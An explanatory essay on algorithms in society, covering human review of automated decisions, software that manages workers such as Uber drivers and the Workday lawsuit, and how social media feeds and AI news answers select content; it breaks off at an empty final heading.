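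People don't always defer to a computer's score. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two equally accurate models of an applicant's chance of admission to a selective American university. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, yet showing officers the more favourable score barely changed an applicant's chance of getting in, so the officers clearly weren't just following the score. The experiment can't show whether they weighed the score carefully or hardly looked at it. It also can't show whether they corrected any errors, because there is no agreed right answer in admissions.

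Lee and colleagues also summarise studies of reviewers elsewhere, which had mixed results. In Allegheny County, staff who screened calls about possible child abuse were less likely to follow the risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. The score alone would have produced a 20% gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation, and the staff narrowed it to 9%. But in an experiment, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. And Kentucky's judges departed from the recommendation and set harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

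### Refusing a claim in 1.2 seconds

Even a skilled reviewer who is willing to overrule a computer can't catch its errors without time to read the cases. In the United States, health insurers usually need a doctor to approve a refusal on medical grounds. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) described how Cigna, a large insurer, met that requirement. A program compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. When they didn't match, the program sent the claims in batches to a company doctor, who signed the refusals. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

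At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the process sped up payment for routine procedures and didn't deny anyone care, since patients had already had the treatment. Those patients could still get the bill. No doctor could have opened a patient's record in 1.2 seconds, so the review added only a signature to the program's decision, whether or not the list of accepted treatments was a good one.

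### Who takes the blame

A person's signature on an automated decision can affect who is blamed when something goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failures, even when that person had little control over what happened, and that this protects the system's makers. She named the idea after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

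One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early accounts blamed on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led them to think it was shut. The light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was in control, and relied on the driver to step in. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had plainly neglected her job, but Uber had given her the sort of task that Bainbridge thought people couldn't do for long.

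Elish's account and Albright's, in which the recommendation takes blame away from the person, can both be true because they concern different moments. When deciding a case, a judge knows that agreeing with the recommendation is safer than disagreeing. After a disaster nobody can ignore, the public and the courts look for someone who could have stopped it. A caseworker can therefore have good reason to follow the computer and still get the blame when it is wrong.

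In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies, the legal and policy scholar Ben Green argues more broadly that governments use the promise of a human reviewer to justify algorithms that would otherwise look too risky, despite evidence that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. In his view, the policies make bad systems look acceptable without making them safer, and shift responsibility from the officials who chose the system to the staff who operate it. The *Loomis* case fits this description, since the Wisconsin court accepted a secret formula partly because the judge could disagree with it.

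The argument is weakest in its first step, which is too general. The staff in Allegheny County and a tenth of the bail judges did catch errors, and if a government removed such people, more bad decisions would go through. But Green doesn't propose removing them. He wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works, and then to get public approval. Cigna's arrangement could not pass that test, but an agency with reviewers as good as Allegheny County's could.

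### What makes reviewers better

One remedy is to have the reviewer decide before she sees the computer's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports in a summary of research on people that this reduces over-reliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several designs that make people think first and found that they worked better than adding explanations, though participants liked them least. Deciding first also takes longer, since the reviewer has to do the whole job herself. It doesn't always work, either, since some doctors in the skin-disease study gave up correct answers even though they had all answered first.

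According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the computer's answer is easy compared with working it out alone, but can otherwise increase it. In the skin-disease study, wrong answers were most dangerous when they seemed to have a source behind them. Chanda and colleagues counted 23 cases in which a doctor was right and the program was wrong, but the doctor thought a source supported the program. The doctor abandoned the right answer in 15 of them, compared with 2 of the 25 cases in which the doctor saw no such support.

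A warning about the particular case seems to help more than a general one. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 doctors who had training in AI. As in the Pakistani trial, three of six ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating based on the opinions of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, although the true effect could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 points. The method depends on the other models not making the same mistake.

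Mosier and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of whether the researchers had held them accountable, checked more and made fewer errors, but perhaps careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

Reviewers tend to miss errors that are rare, and agencies can address this by planting errors among the real cases. Airports already insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tell screeners when they have missed one. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets once they became rare again. The same may not hold for benefit files, where an error is harder to define than a weapon in a bag. But an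 agency that plants wrong decisions can at least measure what share of them its reviewers catch, which few agencies know.

Reviewers also need to know what happens to their corrections. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the job more interesting, but no change to the interface removed their doubt, because the lecturer withheld most of their feedback from the assistant.

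Some errors don't show up in any single file. A nurse checking one patient's score in the biased American hospital program could not have noticed that Black patients scored lower than equally sick white patients. Researchers found the bias by comparing thousands of patients, and the bail study identified the weak judges by looking at results across many cases. An agency could likewise have its reviewers study a random sample of files closely instead of checking every file briefly. Giving 10,000 files one minute each takes about 167 hours. In the same time, reviewers could spend 25 minutes on each of 400 files, enough to estimate a 5% error rate to within about two percentage points and to see what the errors have in common. But the other 9,600 people would get no individual check and would depend on an appeal to correct any mistake.

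### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and disregard, override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

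These rules address overseers' knowledge and authority better than their attention and time. Doctors fresh from a 20-hour course still went along with ChatGPT's errors, which suggests that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 goes further and requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks are important because Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) that pairs overlooked problems the computer had not announced and followed its false instructions as often as people working alone.

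Article 14 doesn't set a number of errors that a reviewer has to catch, or require anyone to count them. An employer could buy a system with a clear display and an override button, train its recruiters, and never learn whether they had stopped any wrongful rejections.

The duties were to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

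## How computers organise work

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, schedule, pace, rate or dismiss workers. The software can be a short program that fills a shift roster or a model that picks the driver for an airport trip. A recruiter who checks a hiring program makes one decision about each applicant, but software that manages workers may make dozens of decisions about each of them every day, such as which parcel to deliver next, and usually nobody checks these decisions.

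Monitoring only collects information, such as a scanner's log of every item a warehouse worker picks. If a program uses that log to set the worker's target for the next day, that is algorithmic management. Employers often combine the two, but in a survey of EU workers, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that tracking by camera, GPS or wearable sensor is associated with less autonomy and more intense work whether or not software also manages the worker. Researchers who don't separate the two may therefore blame scheduling software for strain that comes from being watched.

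### One trip on Uber

Uber's British service is unusually well documented because drivers have used data protection law to get their own records. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyses the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips.

When a passenger asks for a ride, the software picks a driver and sends an offer to his phone. He sees the offer, but not which other drivers were free or why the software chose him.

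The software also sets the price. Fares used to depend on distance and time, and Uber kept a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's fee separately, based on the place, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. Drivers see their fee but not the fare, and Uber forbids them to ask the passenger. The app now shows them Uber's average cut for the week, but not its cut of each trip.

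Uber drivers can refuse an offer, and Uber records how many they accept. Drivers suspected that refusing one trip brought them fewer offers afterwards. One wondered, "Is the system trying to ignore me?" When ten minutes pass without an offer, a driver can't tell whether the software is penalising him or nobody nearby wants a ride, so he may accept bad trips to avoid a possible penalty.

After the trip, the passenger rates the driver, who sees his average but generally not who marked him down or why. Nearly everyone gives five stars, so a four-star rating counts against a driver. Drivers for Lyft, Uber's American rival, averaged 4.975 around Los Angeles in the data from *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026). Ratings can also carry customers' prejudice into the software. *Changing the five star rating scale can eliminate effects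 of racism* (Ravanera) summarises a study in which customers rated non-white workers lower on a five-star scale, and the gap disappeared after the platform offered only two choices.

The last step is deactivation, when the platform closes a worker's account. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* describes how penalties for online platform workers start with the loss of better-paid work and end with automatic deactivation for falling below a performance threshold. The worker learns that the account is closed but may not see the evidence.

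### Why surveys give such different figures

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked managers which of 15 tools their firms used. The European Commission's AIM-WORK study surveyed 70,316 workers, according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports the study's results. EPRS (2025), a study from the European Parliament's research service, gives the figures from two other surveys, both from 2024.

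| Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries | The firm has at least one of 15 tools that instruct, monitor or evaluate workers | 90% in the US, 79% in four European countries, 40% in Japan |
| EU workers (AIM-WORK) | Software automatically sets their shifts | 24% |
| EU workers (AIM-WORK) | Software automatically assigns their tasks | 21% |
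| EU workers (European Working Conditions Survey) | Algorithmic management affects them | 42.3% |
| Firms (European Survey of Enterprises on New and Emerging Risks) | The firm uses algorithmic management | 14.5% |

The OECD's figures are high partly because they include monitoring. A firm counts even if it only records working hours electronically and uses the tool for a few staff. The share of firms using such software can also differ from the share of workers they employ. If these firms are mostly large, 14.5% of firms could easily employ 40% of workers. The AIM-WORK figures are the best guide to how many people take instructions from a program, because they cover particular decisions that workers can recognise. They could still be too low, since some workers may not know that a program drew up their roster.

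### The case for letting software assign work

Unlike a dispatcher with a radio, a program can compare hundreds of free cars. In *Disruptive Change in the Taxi Business* (2016), Judd Cramer and Alan Krueger compared Uber drivers with taxi drivers in several American cities. The share of working time spent with a passenger in the car was about 30% higher for Uber drivers. Cramer and Krueger thought better matching was one reason, along with Uber's size, its flexible prices and inefficient taxi regulations.

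Software can also reduce suspicion of favouritism. Warehouse pickers collect items from shelves according to a list, and some lists involve heavier goods or longer walks. Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* explains that pickers worry about whether managers share out the lists fairly. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, tested this at a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba. The experiment lasted 15 days and involved 50 workers, according to Olin Blog (2021). Half the workers got their lists from a machine and half from a person, but the machine and the person followed the same rule. Workers rated the machine's assignments about one standard deviation fairer, and those who got their lists from it picked 16% to 18% more efficiently.

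The rule was the same for both groups, so the experiment measured the harm done by suspecting favouritism, not by favouritism itself. A manager might get some of the same benefit by letting workers see how she distributes the lists.

In an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts a list of cases drawn up by either a manager or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists cut the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points, because managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts and the algorithm did not match them this way. A warehouse loses little by ignoring who is good at what, because most pickers can handle most picking lists. In Peru, the managers used knowledge that improved the assignments, though a better algorithm could perhaps have used the analysts' experience too.

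Workers' trust in a computer can also be used against them. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 382 people do production tasks in the video game Minecraft under human, AI or mixed management. The AI manager gave lower ratings and paid 40% less, yet the workers were no less motivated and didn't find it less fair. Workers' sense of fairness is therefore weak evidence that a system treats them fairly.

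### Pay that drivers can't reconstruct

In the year after dynamic pricing, Uber's average cut per trip in the British data stayed at 25%, as the company had claimed, but its median cut was 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. Because Uber took its largest shares from the most expensive trips, the average understates its share of total fares. If it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average cut is 25%, but it has kept £17 of the £50, or 34%. Binns and his colleagues calculate that what Uber kept per driver for each hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38% from the period before February 2022, to £11.70, an increase that no driver could have discovered from his own screen.

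Drivers' hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, fell 14%, from £22.20 to £19.06, if their waiting time counts as work, but only 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91, if it doesn't. Most of the loss therefore came from longer waits. Uber doesn't pay for waiting, so an extra driver costs it almost nothing and can shorten passengers' waits. This may explain why software that matches people so well can leave drivers idle. Both findings can be right, because Cramer and Krueger compared Uber with taxis, whereas the British study compared Uber with its own past.

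Drivers also lost their sense of what a trip would pay. A statistical model fitted to one year's trips had usually predicted the next year's pay well, but one fitted to 2022 trips failed completely for 2023. A model fitted to 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well, so drivers could relearn the pattern if Uber stopped changing it.

The 258 drivers were volunteers out of about 100,000, and may have joined the study because they were already unhappy. Passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed over the period. The study therefore can't establish how much dynamic pricing contributed to the fall in pay.

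The Lyft study had a stronger design and a more positive result. In February 2024, Lyft began to guarantee drivers in some markets at least 70% of what their passengers paid each week, after taxes and similar charges. If passengers paid $1,000 and a driver earned $650, Lyft added $50. It also began showing drivers the passenger's payment and Lyft's cut for every trip. Li and her colleagues compared drivers around Los Angeles who got the new terms with similar drivers who hadn't yet. Those with the new terms drove between 8.6% and 33.3% more hours a week, depending on the method, and earned more per hour.

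The guarantee and the new information arrived together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The study also counted drivers' time only from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger, because Lyft's data didn't show when they were waiting. In Britain, leaving out waiting time nearly doubled measured hourly pay and hid most of its fall. Lyft's drivers may well have gained, but the study can't show whether they also waited longer.

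### Pace, hours and appeals

Outside platform work, the evidence on pace comes mostly from surveys. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), another analysis of AIM-WORK, found that some combinations of monitoring and algorithmic management were associated with less autonomy and more intense work, but almost only in central and eastern Europe. In western member states the effects were generally neutral. The paper attributes this difference to labour market institutions, which would include unions and employment law. That is plausible, but a survey taken once can't rule out that firms in the east use the software for different jobs.

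Shops can be efficient without unpredictable shifts. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (2018), by Joan Williams, Susan Lambert, Saravanan Kesavan and colleagues, describes an experiment in which some Gap clothing stores gave staff more regular hours. Sales in those stores rose by about 7% compared with the others. When a scheduling program cuts a shift because few customers are expected, the lost sales are harder to count than the saved wages.

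A manager may be unable to help a worker who thinks the software is wrong. In the OECD survey, 27% of managers who used such tools said they couldn't follow the logic of the output, and 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of several drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. It found that the decisions were automated and that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in them.

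### Mobley v. Workday

When many employers use the same screening tool, it is also unclear whom a rejected applicant should sue, because the employer and the software's maker can each blame the other. *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether the maker can be held liable. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in 2023. He doesn't need to prove that Workday meant to discriminate, because American law also forbids some practices that disproportionately harm a protected group without good reason. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but held that Workday could be treated as an employer in the case, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

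In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people aged 40 or over to join the age claim. In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed even for applicants outside the state, because the plaintiffs say Workday designs and runs the screening from its headquarters there. That ruling did not decide whether anyone suffered discrimination, as lawyers explain in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

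More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse permission for wider classes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says that it is a vendor that made none of the decisions, and that each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features and how to set them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

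Workday also points out that plaintiffs reported the same rejections and lack of replies from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or get no answer. The important comparison is between older and younger applicants where a feature was on, but Workday itself says the data handed over in the case doesn't include ages. If the judge requires applicants to pursue their claims employer by employer, each employer's records will be a small sample, and a bias across hundreds of employers will be much harder to prove.

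### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, presumes that people who work through a platform are employees if the platform directs and controls them. It also regulates the platforms' software. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while workers are off duty, according to Crowell & Moring's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms And Individuals Working For Them* (2025). They also may not try to predict who will join a union, and they must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them.

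Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker is entitled to written reasons and a review. These protections also cover self-employed workers, so a courier can use them without first proving that he is an employee. The rules would give Uber's deactivated drivers most of what they lacked, provided the person deciding actually examines the case.

Only four member states, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) lists the same four and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it. Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft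 by late November, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). The Commission can take late governments to court, but a directive generally doesn't bind private companies until it is in national law, so couriers in Germany still have to wait for its protections.

The directive also covers only platforms. A supermarket worker whose shifts come from similar software gets none of these rights from it.

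### California's law on dismissal

California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers ordinary employers. From 1 July 2027, they may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely on it "primarily", a person has to corroborate the result, and the employer has to tell the employee in writing that it used the system. The employee can then ask for a description of the data. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that the law doesn't define "primarily", so employers and courts will have to work out whether the term applies when a human reviewer never disagrees with the system.

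Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025. The new law doesn't cover hiring, promotion, job assignments or independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. It therefore wouldn't have helped Mobley, and it doesn't protect gig workers who are contractors, although deactivation by software is a familiar risk for them.

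The requirement to corroborate also has a gap, because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the result instead of other evidence, such as personnel files and interviews. Suppose a faulty scanner records a warehouse worker as idle for three hours, and a program recommends dismissing him. A reviewer who checks the scanner's log will find the same three hours and could treat the result as corroborated. She would discover the fault only if she asked his supervisor or looked at what he had packed.

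## How computers choose what people read and see

Unlike a warehouse worker, who can't ignore the program that sets his targets, a reader can scroll past anything a program shows her, but she can't look at everything. In 1971 the economist Herbert Simon pointed out that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and that people then have to divide their attention efficiently among too many sources. Deeshaa's *Herbert Simon — Information consumes attention* (2015) reprints the passage.

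Suppose 1,700 posts could appear in someone's feed today. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take almost five hours. Something has to choose which posts the person sees, and people disagree about what should make that choice and by what standard.

### Editors, search engines, feeds and AI answers

A newspaper editor picks a few dozen stories out of hundreds and gives every reader the same ones. Readers can compare the front page with a rival paper's, and they know who is responsible for the choices.

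A search engine orders pages by how relevant they are likely to be to the reader's own question. Early versions of Google did this partly by counting links from other pages as votes. Readers can look further down the list, but research on search engines shows that the order of results can influence their behaviour and political beliefs, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026).

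A feed usually doesn't start from a question, so the software infers what a reader wants from what she and people like her did before. Each reader gets a different selection, which makes it hard for anyone to criticise the selection as a whole. An AI answer starts from a question, but it replaces the list of pages with a few paragraphs of new text, whereas a feed at least shows posts as their authors wrote them.

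### From 1,700 candidates to one feed

X, formerly Twitter, is unusually easy to study because it has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces what the 2025 version does when a user opens the "For You" feed. The system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts she follows and some that models of her interests suggest. It drops posts more than 48 hours old and posts she has already seen. A predictive model then estimates the chance that she will react to each remaining post in any of 15 ways, such as liking it, replying or reposting it.

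The software multiplies each chance by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. By default, it cuts the total by a quarter if the user doesn't follow the author, and by another quarter if the post is a reply. Optional filters can then remove posts that X's language model, Grok, has labelled as spam, gore, adult content or violence, and the software adds advertisements last.

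A small example shows how much depends on the weights. Post A is a pleasant photo, and post B is a provocative opinion.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with equal weights | Score if a reply counts as ten likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 4% | 5% | 0.09 | 0.54 |

The photo comes first if likes and replies have equal weight, but the opinion post comes first if a reply counts for more than 1.5 likes. Changing the weights changes the result without changing the predictions, just as moving the bank's cut-off for loans does. Somebody at the company made an editorial decision by choosing how much a reply counts, even though nobody there chose the opinion post or has ever seen it.

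In 2023, X ranked posts using weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, so one reply counted as much as 27 likes. Its 2025 code contained 30 weights, all with a default of zero, and left out the values X used. Li and Gao (2026) report in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the weight for a reply had fallen to 5.0 in the values X published in August 2026.

X has also made more obvious editorial choices. Its 2023 code quadrupled the scores of posts from users with a blue checkmark, which anyone can buy, when ranking them for those users' followers, and doubled the scores for everyone else. This is much like a newspaper printing letters from paying subscribers first. Bekavac and Mayer found that these boosts no longer run in the 2025 version. The prediction model still uses the checkmark, but the published code doesn't show whether it raises a post's score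 or by how much.

Adding the reactions together also affects which posts rank highest, because a large enough chance of one reaction can make up for the lack of another. In the example, a third post with a 60% chance of a like and no chance of a reply would score 0.60 and beat post B, even with replies weighted tenfold. Li and Gao argue that this helps misinformation, which tends to attract quick reactions. In their data from the 2024 US election, they compared posts with the same total number of reactions. Replies made up 33.0% of the reactions to posts that linked to low-credibility sites and 46.4% for posts that linked to high-credibility sites.

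Li and Gao then rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm as a simulation. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility posts and sometimes increased it. It worked much better to hold back posts until the model predicted that they would get enough replies and quotations. But Li and Gao count replies as thoughtful, including insults. If a platform adopted their rule, people who spread false stories could learn to provoke arguments.

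### What engagement ranking promotes

Platforms say that people react to what they want to see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on 806 Twitter users. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Each user then answered questions about all of these tweets, in random order.

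The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also made readers feel somewhat worse about those opponents. Users liked the ranked tweets very slightly better overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones (by 0.18). So, at least for politics, people's reactions to tweets are a poor guide to what they say they want.

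The researchers also reordered each person's twenty or so tweets by how much that person said they wanted to see similar ones. This reduced anger and hostility, but mostly by removing posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by stated preference would therefore please readers more but might not expose them to better arguments. With so few tweets per person, though, the exercise can't show what would happen on a platform that chooses from thousands.

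### Experiments that changed people's feeds

Milli and colleagues measured how people felt just after reading each tweet, and those feelings may not last. Several experiments conducted with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 US election looked for lasting effects. In one, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023).

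People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms each day than participants who kept the ranked feed. Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that the chronological group spent 37% more time there than the average American user, and the ranked group 73% more. People with the chronological feed also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though fewer uncivil ones on Facebook. The change of feed did not significantly affect their political attitudes or knowledge.

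Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the popular idea that feeds keep people among those who agree with them. They cut the share of posts from politically like-minded sources to 36.2% for some of 23,377 users, while the others saw 53.7%. After three months, they found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes. A later paper from 2020 data, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), describes a cut of about 70% in posts from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. This also had no measurable effect, though average users had already seen little from such sources.

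Experiments on X had different results. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from the summer of 2024 that used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people without X's help. A language model identified posts that expressed contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After a week with far fewer of these posts, people rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100. A separate group who saw more of them rated those supporters 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

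In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 X users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks, regardless of which they had used before. Among people who had used the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. Their policy priorities and views on the war in Ukraine also moved in a conservative direction, but their party loyalties and feelings about the other party didn't. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one changed none of these views.

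*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment with redesigned rankings, which tested five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. It followed 9,386 participants for up to six months around the 2024 election. One ranking promoted posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another added news from credible outlets. Together, the five reduced hostility between parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. People spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, which is some evidence that a platform can make its feed calmer without losing its audience. Participants also reported slightly fewer good experiences.

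### Why some experiments changed attitudes

Gauthier and colleagues have a good explanation for why turning a ranking on can matter when turning it off doesn't. The ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was turned off, so they still saw those activists' posts in a chronological feed. The Meta experiment took the ranking away from people who had already used it, so it could easily have missed an effect that happened years earlier.

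This explanation rests on the 1,206 participants who had started with the chronological feed, a fairly small group. They had chosen that feed themselves, and people who do so may respond differently to a ranked feed. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar facts but couldn't rule out differences in personality.

The amount of politics in the feed also varied. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020. Among Piccardi's participants, the average was 32%, partly because the researchers had excluded people who saw hardly any politics. The researchers also changed only the posts they expected to do harm. A chronological feed changes the whole feed. On Facebook it brought less incivility but more untrustworthy content, and these two changes may have had opposite effects.

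These findings conflict less than they appear to. In their Facebook experiment, Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Stray and colleagues found an effect about a quarter of that size, which the Facebook experiment would probably have missed. A shift of 0.03 standard deviations is tiny for one person, but it could matter in a close election if it applied to millions of people.

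None of these experiments could test what happens when a platform changes everyone's feed. If angry posts attract more readers, politicians have a reason to write them, and those posts also appear in chronological feeds. Participants whose feeds changed still read posts that people had written for the old ranking. The experiments may therefore underestimate what rankings do to politics, though nobody knows by how much.

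### How an AI answer selects its sources

When someone asks an AI assistant about the news, the software typically turns the question into one or more searches, retrieves pages and passes selected passages to a language model, which writes an answer, often with links. Each step leaves something out. Suppose a town tells residents on Monday to boil their water and withdraws the warning on Wednesday. If the search finds only an article from Monday, the answer will cite a reliable source, summarise it accurately and still be wrong. If it finds articles from both days, the model has to identify which one is current.

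For *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC asked four AI assistants questions about the news. Its journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers. Of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or didn't appear in the article.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a larger study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, involved 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Journalists graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common problem was missing or misleading sourcing, which affected 31% of answers. About 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

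The 45% figure is easy to misread, because an answer can be true and still link to the wrong article. The journalists also work for organisations that compete with these assistants for readers, and they didn't grade ordinary news articles for comparison. The assistants have changed a lot since mid-2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current versions. But most readers apparently don't check the sources, so even a much lower error rate would matter.

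### Fewer visits to the original pages

The Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025) analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of cases, compared with 15% when it didn't. They clicked on a source cited in the summary only 1% of the time.

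Google's summaries appear more often when people search with full questions. A single fact can often answer these, so some of those searchers might not have clicked on anything even without a summary. The gap may therefore not be entirely due to the summaries. If it were, and summaries appeared on half of all searches, visits to the listed pages would fall from 150 to about 120 per 1,000 searches. A publisher that relies on advertising would lose about a fifth of its income from those searches.

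Readers can benefit when an AI answer saves them a click, for example when they only want to know when a museum closes. The lost visit matters more when the page took work to produce. A local newspaper may spend weeks on an investigation that an AI answer condenses into three sentences. If readers never visit the paper's site, it has less money for the next investigation, and the AI assistant then has less to summarise. Paying publishers could solve this, but a large newspaper group is in a much better position to negotiate than a small paper or a volunteer who runs a website about local birds.

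### The case for automated selection

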